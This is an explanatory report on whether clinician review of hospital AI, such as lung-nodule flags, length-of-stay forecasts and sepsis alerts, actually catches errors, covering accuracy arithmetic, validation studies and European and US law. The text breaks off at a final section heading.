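# Clinician review of hospital AI: how imaging flags and length-of-stay forecasts are checked, and whether the checks catch errors

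## What is being checked, and what counts as a check?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for disease on medical images and to forecast what will happen to patients, such as how many days they will stay or whether they are likely to get worse. ASTP (2025), the technology policy office of the US health department, found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, most often to predict inpatients' risks or how their health would change. Policies and laws commonly require a clinician to examine an output before it affects a patient, with the power to accept, change or reject it. This is clinician review, which many hospital policies call "human validation". The requirement is based on the assumption that the person checking will catch the software's errors.

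Joseph (2025), in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI*, describes an AI tool of each kind. The length-of-stay model runs overnight on patient records and gives nurses and case managers (who arrange what happens after discharge) an estimate of how many more days each patient will stay. Over 3,184 hospital stays on four wards in the summer of 2025, it reached an R² of 0.41 to 0.58, a measure explained below. On the targeted wards, average stays for complicated discharges were 5–10% shorter than before the pilot. The imaging tool is a "second reader" for lung nodules, small growths on a chest CT scan that can be early cancers. In a pilot of 1,126 scans, detection of small nodules that needed action rose by 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 13.9), and radiologists took no longer to report.

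Joseph concedes that the imaging AI and the radiologists each sometimes missed things the other found, but adds that "because workflows always included human double-checks, patient care was not compromised". A lot of hospital policy relies on some version of that claim, but Joseph's evidence for it is thin. The paper has a single author, the length-of-stay pilot was observational with no randomised controls, and the radiology case is partly hypothetical, since Joseph asks the reader to "assume" a model with, "let's say, generously", about 25% false positives. The paper also describes the length-of-stay setting as a single hospital in one passage and a 48-hospital system in another, and says in some places that the radiology results cover eight weeks and in others six months.

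The claim is still a testable hypothesis, because Joseph doesn't report how many errors the AI made or how many of them clinicians corrected. At first, a second radiologist reviewed only the scans on which the AI and the first radiologist disagreed, so this check left out scans where both missed the same nodule. Joseph also writes that the tool required a final human judgment "when unsure", so not in every case. The absence of reported harm is weak evidence too, since a missed nodule can take far longer than eight weeks to make someone ill.

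### What the software puts in front of a clinician

Imaging AI can mark the picture, for example with a box around a suspected nodule, attach a probability to the mark or to the whole scan, or change a scan's place in the queue so that a possible brain bleed is read before a routine follow-up. Software that reorders the queue is a triage tool, and it gives the clinician very little to examine. Under the US regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, triage software notifies clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting, but it may not point to a location in the image or remove any case from the queue. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, likewise describes a triage product that gives no information from its analysis beyond triage and notification. The radiologist learns that the software moved a scan up and has to read the scan to work out why.

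Predictive AI produces a number, either the expected days left in hospital or a risk score, such as a 30% chance of deterioration. In Joseph's hospital, the number came with a colour (red for a likely long stay), a confidence estimate and the factors that raised or lowered the forecast, such as the lack of a support plan after discharge.

Imaging flags are easier to check than length-of-stay forecasts. A radiologist who doubts a flag can look at the same scan and see whether there is a nodule inside the marked box. When a nurse doubts a forecast of nine more days, the outcome hasn't happened yet, so the nurse can only weigh the forecast against what else is known about the patient. Sometimes that is enough. Staff in Joseph's pilot, for example, pointed out that the model didn't account for patients who had no transport home.

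R², the share of the variation between patients that a model accounts for, indicates how much doubt a forecast deserves. A model that gave every patient the ward average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The typical error is the standard deviation of actual stays multiplied by the square root of (1 − R²). If that standard deviation is five days, the typical error is about 3.8 days at an R² of 0.41 and about 3.2 days at 0.58. A forecast of four days therefore means something like "between tomorrow and the end of next week", which is useful for deciding whom to discuss first but a poor basis for booking an ambulance.

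### From a score to a flag

For most flags, the model gives each scan or patient a score, and it flags those that score above a threshold set by the manufacturer or the hospital. There are two kinds of error: a false alarm, where a patient without the condition is flagged, and a miss, where a patient with the condition is not. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

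Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. Joseph's hypothetical lung model has a sensitivity of about 95%, and its specificity is 75% if "25% false positives" means that it flags a quarter of healthy scans. The phrase could also mean that a quarter of the flags are wrong, which would describe a far better tool. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 scans, 1%, or 100 scans, show a nodule that matters.

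| | Nodule present | No nodule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 95 | 2,475 | 2,570 |
| No flag | 5 | 7,425 | 7,430 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,570 flags, 95 are correct. This share, 3.7% or about one in 27, is the tool's positive predictive value. It is low because healthy scans outnumber the others 99 to 1, so even a modest error rate among healthy scans produces far more false flags than true ones. Raising the threshold until sensitivity drops to 85% and specificity rises to 90% makes 7.9% of flags correct, but the tool then misses 15 nodules instead of five.

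The other way to raise the share of correct flags is to choose which patients the tool is used on. If 10% of the scans had a nodule, about 30% of the original tool's flags would be right, with no change to the software. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement from five radiology societies, recommend choosing patients with this in mind. Their example is software that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The condition is more common among inpatients, so a hospital that runs the tool only on inpatients gets fewer false alarms. They also advise buyers to look at predictive values at the local prevalence before sensitivity, specificity or overall accuracy, since predictive values show how often the tool's results will be right for the patients a radiologist sees.

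A radiologist who rejected all 2,570 flags without looking would be right 96% of the time but would dismiss 95 real nodules. The five missed nodules are among the 7,430 unflagged scans, about one in 1,500, so someone who reviews only the flags will never find them. Radiologists normally read the whole scan anyway, which gives them a chance to catch these misses. A ward nurse who responds to risk alerts may have no routine for checking patients without alerts.

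The catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewing clinician corrects, therefore needs separate figures for false alarms and misses. In the example, the AI makes 2,480 errors. A reviewer who cleared every false alarm but found none of the missed nodules would have a combined catch rate of 99.8%.

### Testing the model and reviewing the output

Before the lung tool went live, the committee in Joseph's account had it run on 500 of the hospital's own CT scans. Sensitivity held up at 0.96, though the tool also marked harmless scars and calcifications. Testing a model on a hospital's own past patients before use is called local validation. It is easily confused with clinician review, especially when policies call the latter "human validation", but clinician review assesses a single output rather than the model. A sensitivity of 0.96 means the tool missed about 4% of the positive cases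 in the test, but it can't be used to identify which new scans the tool will get wrong.

A clinician also cannot validate a tool by looking at one case. Brady and colleagues cite a commercial breast-screening tool whose software update substantially changed the share of women recalled for further tests, until its users recalibrated the threshold. No single mammogram would have revealed the change. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make the same distinction between "real-time" oversight, where a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report, and "systemic" oversight, where someone watches results over many patients and has the model retrained if it drifts.

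A *Health Affairs* study based on 2023 data, summarised by Healthcare Dive, found that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had tested their accuracy on the hospital's own data. In 2024, 82% evaluated their predictive AI for accuracy and 79% evaluated or monitored it after introduction, according to Healthcare Dive's report on the ASTP brief. But ASTP adds that fewer hospitals did this for all or most of their models. Where nobody has tested a model locally, the only check on it is the clinician's review of its output.

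The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for EU institutions, states in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that a system isn't ready for use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

### A check and a signature

Brady and colleagues break the risk from AI errors into four parts: how often the tool errs, how likely someone in the workflow is to notice an error, how likely they are to correct it once they notice, and what happens to the patient if they don't. Multiplying the second and third parts gives the catch rate. For example, if staff notice 80% of errors and correct 90% of those they notice (invented figures), they catch 72%.

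In the same statement, Brady and colleagues give a mixed account of how often users catch AI errors. They write that users typically identify a tool's failures before the report is final, but elsewhere they point to recent studies that question whether humans and machines reliably catch each other's mistakes. They also point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can look after patients and reliably correct complex AI at the same time.

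Whether clinicians can catch errors in AI output depends partly on what the checking consists of. A careful review and a reflexive click may leave the same name and time in a patient's record. If the clinician would have signed even if the output had been wrong, the review was not a check. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a decision is in effect automated when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asks whether a human can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. It calls anything less a token gesture or a "rubber stamp". Many medical reviews may fall short of that standard. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a *Lancet* viewpoint in which Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that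 review in health care often becomes cursory approval under time pressure and institutional constraints.

Several groups have tried to list what a real check needs, and their lists overlap a good deal. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) restates the four requirements from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to intervene, control over oneself (not being exhausted, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a medical version by van de Sande and colleagues, which lists knowledge of the system, time, authority and the practical ability to intervene.

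To check a hospital model's output, a clinician first needs information that didn't come from the model, such as the scan itself or a conversation with the patient's family. The model's list of "top factors" is at most a partial check. A nurse can use it to see that a forecast relies on outdated information, but it can't confirm the forecast because it comes from the same calculation.

Clinicians also need time to check flags. At one minute per flag, the 2,570 flags in the example take 43 hours to review and yield 95 nodules. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes the legal scholar Price's warning that "rushed" health care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially where money is short. The EDPS checklist proposes a maximum workload per shift and no other duties while overseeing, which seems hard to do on a busy ward.

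Competence requires a clinician to know both the medicine and how the particular tool tends to fail. Price notes that many clinicians are unfamiliar with how AI works in general. Joseph's radiologists did learn some of their tool's failings in monthly meetings, where they came to recognise the scar tissue that the AI kept marking.

Clinicians who are free to overrule an AI tool can still face extra paperwork and legal exposure if they do. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may mean an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and, if the AI turns out to be right, answering for a delayed cancer diagnosis. Managers can add to the pressure against overriding. The EDPS describes a Polish job-centre algorithm that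 advisers could formally overrule, though some local managers discouraged or forbade it. In Joseph's pilot, nurses worried that administrators would blame them for patients who stayed past the predicted date, and hospital leaders had to promise not to use the tool to judge individual staff.

Last, a check needs a record of what the AI put out, what the clinician decided and why. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should log and analyse every override and audit a sample of all decisions (10% is suggested), including those where nobody objected. The audit matters as much as the log, because an override rate of 2% could come from an excellent model or from staff who have stopped checking its output, and a hospital can tell which only by finding out what the patients actually had.

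## Why should an algorithm not decide alone?

The World Health Organization (WHO) puts "protecting human autonomy" first among its six principles for AI in health. In a text that ICTworks reproduces, WHO warns that AI can transfer decision-making power to machines and says that "humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions". Diplomatic Courier's *WHO Issues Guidelines for Ethical AI in Health Sector* quotes examples of how this could work in practice, such as deciding whether to use AI for a particular decision, or building software that ranks several options instead of giving one. Reviewing every output is therefore only one way to follow the principle.

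WHO's principle is about who holds power. Most of the other reasons not to let an algorithm decide alone are about errors, and they support clinician review only if the clinician can supply what the model lacks.

### Information the model does not have

A model can use only what is in its data, so it can't account for facts that nobody has entered. For example, a patient's daughter may have just offered to take him in, he may not want another operation, or a doctor may have examined him an hour ago and not yet typed up the findings.

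Researchers can sometimes measure how often an algorithm lacks the data it needs. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems, scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the first hour of care, the second version's scores are unreliable until a blood count comes back, and Epic recommends disregarding them until then. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version at four US health systems. Depending on the system, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that first hour and without a blood count. A clinician could at least examine those patients when the model had no reliable score for them.

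A model's predictions can partly reflect what clinicians already suspect. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. That version reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, according to Mirugwe (2026) in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles* reports that accuracy fell to 62% on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares the model's performance before tests and treatment to a coin toss. The researchers suspect that the health data encoded clinicians' suspicions. If so, a doctor who treats the score as an independent second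 opinion is counting her own suspicion twice.

The second version seems to depend on this less. A common measure of such models is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). Wong and colleagues found that the AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, when they counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when scores from after the first lactate order were removed.

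Missing information is the best argument for clinician review, because a clinician who knows the patient can correct the error within a single case.

### Changes in patients, scanners and practice

A model can also fail because a hospital differs from those that supplied the model's training data. In 2021, when hundreds of US hospitals already had the first Epic model, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 past stays at their hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. About one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. Only 183 flagged patients, or one for every 38 flagged stays, had sepsis that clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

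These results differ from Epic's own partly because the two sides defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and at those where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

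Epic released the second version in 2022, with a different type of model that hospitals can tune to their own patients. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 test on 227,091 hospital visits, the new version did better than the old one at all four health systems (the old one's AUROC was 0.65–0.84). Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. To catch 60% of cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get very different results.

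A meta-analysis of 22 studies found that Epic's sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. That is a fair reply for the hospitals that have upgraded. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

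Scanners can cause the same problem. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial tool on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine, using the same threshold for all.

| Machine | Mammograms flagged | Cancers missed, of those found in screening |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 |
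| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 |

The manufacturer had trained the tool mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Even with a lower threshold for Philips images, it missed eight of the 33 cancers. This was a simulation on past images with few cancers, and the AI decided alone. But each screening site used only one machine at a time, so a radiologist at a Philips site would have had no scores from other machines for comparison and might have concluded that her patients were unusually healthy.

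Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that a similar problem can arise over time. In 2023 they ran Google's mammography AI at 12 London sites, without letting it affect care, using a threshold chosen from 2016 data. The AI would have recalled 11–12% of women for further tests, compared with 4–5% for the first human reader. It still ranked the mammograms as well as it had on the older data, so the problem was the threshold. After about two weeks of pooled results, the team raised the threshold, which lowered the AI's recall rate to 6.7% at one screening service but only to 10% at the other.

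A smaller decline is much harder to notice. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to predict which primary-care patients will enter hospital or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's scores from 2016 with those from 2020. The share of flags that were correct fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and there were 18,288 more false alarms. The paper found no significant decline before the COVID-19 pandemic. The share fell partly because admissions and deaths became rarer, dropping from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients, while the analysis still flagged the riskiest tenth.

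With that decline from 18.3% to 14.3%, a clinician sees one fewer correct flag in every 25. Detecting the difference reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level) would require knowing what happened to about 1,300 flagged patients from each period. Even careful clinician review can't provide this information.

Monitoring an algorithm across many patients can reveal changes that clinicians reviewing individual outputs would miss. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, all of whose output is reviewed by people. When the description attached to one type of MRI series changed, one algorithm stopped receiving images. Reviewers had no output to reject, but the monitoring team noticed because the algorithm's weekly count of runs had dropped to zero.

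But monitoring often depends on data from clinician review. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that hospitals lose their usual audits of disagreements once radiologists stop reading the images. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) explain in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that clinicians' actions can also distort the data. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted harm, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* proposes trials that randomly assign whole units or hospitals to use a model or not.

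### Errors that repeat across patients

Suppose 1,000 patients in different hospitals have the same unusual form of pneumonia. If each patient's doctor has an independent one-in-ten chance of missing it, about 100 patients go undiagnosed, and a second review by equally skilled doctors would catch about 90 of those. If all the hospitals use a model that can't recognise this form, it misses all 1,000, and running it again gives the same result.

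A widely used model can repeat one mistake on a scale that no single clinician could. But doctors' mistakes can also overlap, because they learn from the same textbooks and share some blind spots. A model's mistakes may also differ between hospitals, because those that tune it locally no longer run identical copies.

An algorithm's mistakes may also fall mostly on one group. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second Epic model, without local tuning, at three hospitals in the Boston area. Its sensitivity was 62% overall, 67% in patients over 69 and only 35% in those under 34. It falsely flagged about 32% of the older patients without sepsis, but less than 1% of the younger ones. The model ranked the younger patients well by risk (an AUROC of 0.87), so the gap probably comes from using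 one threshold for everybody. The 35% figure is rough because it comes from 54 cases, of which the model caught 19.

Those 54 cases were spread over 7,647 hospital stays. A doctor whose 25-year-old patient has sepsis but triggered no alert sees one miss, which could be bad luck. Monitoring overall performance can also miss the pattern. *TRIAGE* warns that stable performance across all patients can hide a decline in a vulnerable group. Mirugwe gives the example of a tool that is 92% accurate overall but 74% accurate in one subgroup. If that subgroup makes up a tenth of patients, the tool is 94% accurate for everyone else, so the subgroup lowers the overall figure by only two percentage points.

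AI tools do not always perform worse for some groups of patients. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed from how common sepsis was in each group, and Kelly and colleagues found no systematic demographic disparities in the mammography AI. But it is hard for a reviewer to know whether her own tool has such disparities. Mirugwe cites a review which found that the demographic make-up of the training data was disclosed for fewer than 30% of authorised devices. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health-care quality, advises clinicians to ask whether a tool is less accurate for certain patients. If it misses sepsis in young patients, a nurse who knows this can watch each of them more closely, but usually someone else has to find the error first.

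### Someone to answer for the decision

A patient who disagrees with a decision needs someone who can explain it and change it. WHO's six principles, which ITU (2022) also lists, include autonomy, explainability and accountability. AHRQ suggests that patients ask how their clinician reviews and validates AI outputs, but acknowledges that the clinician may not know much about how well the tool performs.

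Clinician review supplies some of what is missing when an algorithm decides alone. A doctor can explain why she ordered antibiotics, listen to an objection and stop the treatment. But she usually can't explain why a proprietary model gave a score of 40 and not 20, and if she ordered the antibiotics only because of the score, she has no reasons of her own.

It is also unclear who should take the blame when a patient comes to harm. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, considers it unresolved whether the blame lies with the clinician who accepted the output without enough scrutiny, the developer who released an overconfident model or the hospital that installed it without safeguards. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* recommends naming the accountable clinician and institution, and logging the model version and output for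 each decision. A patient would then know whom to ask, but it would be unfair to hold a named radiologist responsible for something like the Philips threshold, which she could not have discovered from the mammogram.

Unlike the arguments based on error, the argument that a person should be answerable for the decision doesn't depend on the clinician being more accurate than the model. It would hold even where AI alone outperforms a clinician who uses it, as some studies have found.

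### Averages and the patient at hand

Gitau argues that "right" has several meanings in medical AI, and that a high score on a test set covers only some of them. His example is software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow samples. A diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, requires these cells to make up at least 10% of the marrow, and experts disagree about borderline cells. A model that is 94% accurate therefore agrees with a particular set of expert labels 94% of the time, which is a weaker claim than being correct 94% of the time.

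The sepsis studies support his point. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores for the same patients against three standard definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The definition that Wong and colleagues used in 2026 counts only patients for whom clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model and the staff both missed a case and nobody ever treated it, the study would have recorded that patient as not having sepsis.

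High average accuracy can also hide failures on the most important cases. If 5% of the cells in a sample are plasma cells, software that misses all of them can still be 95% accurate. Gitau adds that a model may do well on typical plasma cells but fail on the abnormal forms most common in aggressive disease, where the right answer matters most for treatment.

Even an honest probability leaves the individual case open. A model is well calibrated if, among all the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to have the condition. It can't tell a doctor whether her patient is one of them. (Many scores aren't probabilities in the first place: Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 from the sepsis model does not mean a 60% risk.)

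The same objection applies to doctors, whose track records are averages too. But a doctor can gather more evidence about this particular patient by repeating a test, asking a colleague or waiting a few hours to see what changes. Clinician review helps with the individual case to the extent that the doctor does any of this.

Nobody has time to check every output, so Gitau favours models that decline to classify uncertain cases and pass them to an expert. If a model gives a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being something else, a pathologist should review it. But Gitau also notes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and an expert who sees only the uncertain cases will not see the mistakes a model makes with high confidence.

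## What do laws and accreditors require, and who is liable when the check fails?

Few laws require a clinician to examine every AI output before it affects a patient. European data protection law restricts decisions made without real human involvement, and the EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to overrule the software. American device law mostly governs what manufacturers may sell. A California law and a Texas law come closest to requiring an actual review, but the California law applies to insurers, not hospitals.

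### What "solely" rules out

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone treatment would have such an effect, but forecasting bed numbers for next week's staff rota would not, because it changes nothing for any particular patient.

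The article has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and people who explicitly consent. The exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data, which require safeguards and either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. The legal basis that hospitals usually rely on to process records for diagnosis and care does not meet this requirement. A European hospital that wanted software to discharge patients on its own would therefore need the patients' explicit consent or such a law.

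In joint guidelines in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the ICO says the same in its guidance. On this interpretation, a hospital can't escape Article 22 just by having someone click "approve", though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that ruling otherwise would leave a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to. The German court that referred the case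 had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

A length-of-stay forecast could also count as the decision in law if a ward nearly always discharges patients on the date the model gives, no matter who signs the form. It is unclear how far the SCHUFA ruling applies to hospitals, since the case involved credit and two separate companies. The gap in legal protection is smaller when a hospital runs its own model, because the patient can demand an explanation from the organisation that both produced the forecast and made the decision.

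Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply when a doctor weighs a flag against the scan and her own examination. It probably does apply when a doctor copies the flag into the record. If nobody looks at the patients without a flag, the software has in practice determined who gets no extra attention, but it's debatable whether the absence of an alert is a "decision".

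The UK wrote the stricter reading into law with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22 from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act relaxed the rules for many automated decisions but kept tight limits on those that use health data. It also lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful, which could help hospitals a good deal or reduce the requirement to a formality.

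### The AI Act and the French "human guarantee"

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system runs, and to keep its logs for at least six months.

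Neither article requires a person to review each output from a medical device. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two people to separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Because legislators wrote that rule for biometric identification but not for hospitals, a hospital could arguably comply by sampling some outputs and monitoring overall results.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the 2024 Act, also gives hospitals longer to prepare. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the high-risk obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The 2024 Act put software for emergency patient triage in the first group and most imaging AI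 in the second, because it is a medical device. Articles 14 and 26 could still cease to apply directly to medical devices, as the Commission proposed in December 2025 in a separate revision of device law. A length-of-stay model that only helps to plan beds may fall into neither group.

France has had its own rule since its 2021 bioethics law: Article L. 4001-3 of the public health code, commonly called the "human guarantee" (*garantie humaine*). A professional who decides to use a device trained on large datasets must make sure that the patient is told about it and about the resulting interpretation. Professionals must have access to the patient data used and the results produced, and designers must make the system's workings explainable to its users. The article implies that a professional stands between the software and the patient but, despite its common name, sets no standard for how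 carefully that professional must check.

### What American law requires

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software that made it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets a 2016 law that took some decision-support software out of the definition of a medical device. To qualify for this exemption, software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them. The law excludes software that analyses medical images from the exemption, so imaging AI is a device even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

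Developers have struggled to meet the review condition. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the disclosure demands in the 2022 guidance "virtually impossible to meet", partly because companies wanted to protect proprietary information. Under the January 2026 version, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA won't enforce device requirements against certain software merely because it gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. But according to National Law Review, the FDA will now also consider how urgent the clinician's decision is and how automated the software is. A sepsis alert that a nurse must answer within minutes is therefore more likely to count as a device.

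That makes sense, because a nurse in a hurry can't review much. But the test depends on what the manufacturer intends and what information it supplies, so software can pass even if no clinician ever opens the explanation.

For imaging AI, the device rules define the clinician's role more directly. The federal regulation on detection software, which marks suspicious areas, describes a tool that directs clinicians' attention during their own reading and is not intended to replace a radiologist's review. Manufacturers must show in tests that readers perform better with the software than without it. The law rarely requires evidence on how clinicians and software perform together, and here manufacturers gather it before sale, not in the hospitals that buy the tool. The rules also bind manufacturers more than doctors, who may generally use a device "off-label", outside its approved purpose.

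In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) say the gap in federal oversight exists partly because the FDA chose to focus on automated AI with no physician in the loop. The agency would need a much larger budget to cover the rest. In effect, the FDA relies on clinicians to catch errors in software that it doesn't examine closely.

A federal non-discrimination rule covers "patient care decision support tools", which range from AI models to paper flowcharts. Hospitals and other health organisations that receive federal money had until 1 May 2025 to comply. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. This duty belongs to the organisation, and a doctor's signature on each output doesn't discharge it. The organisation might not have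 to identify a sepsis model that misses most young patients if age isn't among the model's inputs, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make that determination, and the law is unusually specific about what they must consider first: the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law matters to hospitals when an insurer decides whether to pay for more days of care. A federal rule sets related limits for private Medicare Advantage plans. SB 1120 still lets insurers automate approvals, which makes sense if the main worry is wrongful refusal.

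Texas regulates the clinician through SB 1188, in force since September 2025. Practitioners may use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations if they stay within their licence, tell their patients and review all records created with AI to the standards of the Texas Medical Board. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and up to $250,000 for a knowing one committed for financial gain. The review requirement plainly covers an AI-drafted note, but it may not cover a risk score that appears on a dashboard and disappears the next day.

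### Accreditors and professional bodies

In 2025, the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and clinician group, issued guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, incident reporting, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The guidance warns about overreliance on AI and recommends more frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions than for administrative tools. None of the elements requires a clinician to review each output or recommends that hospitals measure how many errors their clinicians catch.

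The guidance is voluntary, though the law firm Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* discusses it under the heading "A New Standard of Care". Palmieri and colleagues write more cautiously that the Joint Commission has not yet made it a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers, but that courts may treat it as evidence of what reasonable care requires. They also doubt that many hospitals can follow it. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and only 44% of those using AI had checked their models for bias on their own data.

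A certification programme, also voluntary, followed in 2026. It doesn't certify any particular AI product, as the attorney Tonoc Bonilla (2026) explains. Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) lists what the assessors examined, and the list closely follows the guidance. A hospital with excellent committees could earn the certificate even if its radiologists accepted every AI result.

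Radiologists' own draft standard addresses clinician review much more directly. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a draft resolution prepared with a society for imaging informatics, would restrict the use of AI to licensed physicians who could do the same work without it and can judge whether its output is valid. It advises against sending out or permanently storing AI results unless such a physician has included them in a report. It also says practices should log when users accept, reject or override an output. Another, shorter draft makes monitoring of overrides optional and uses the broader term "practitioner", so the details have clearly been in dispute. Neither draft would create a legal standard of care, and both caution against using the document in lawsuits. Courts have sometimes consulted such standards anyway.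 The fuller draft cites an Arizona opinion in which the court found professional guidelines useful in determining a doctor's duty to a patient.

### Approving everything in ten seconds

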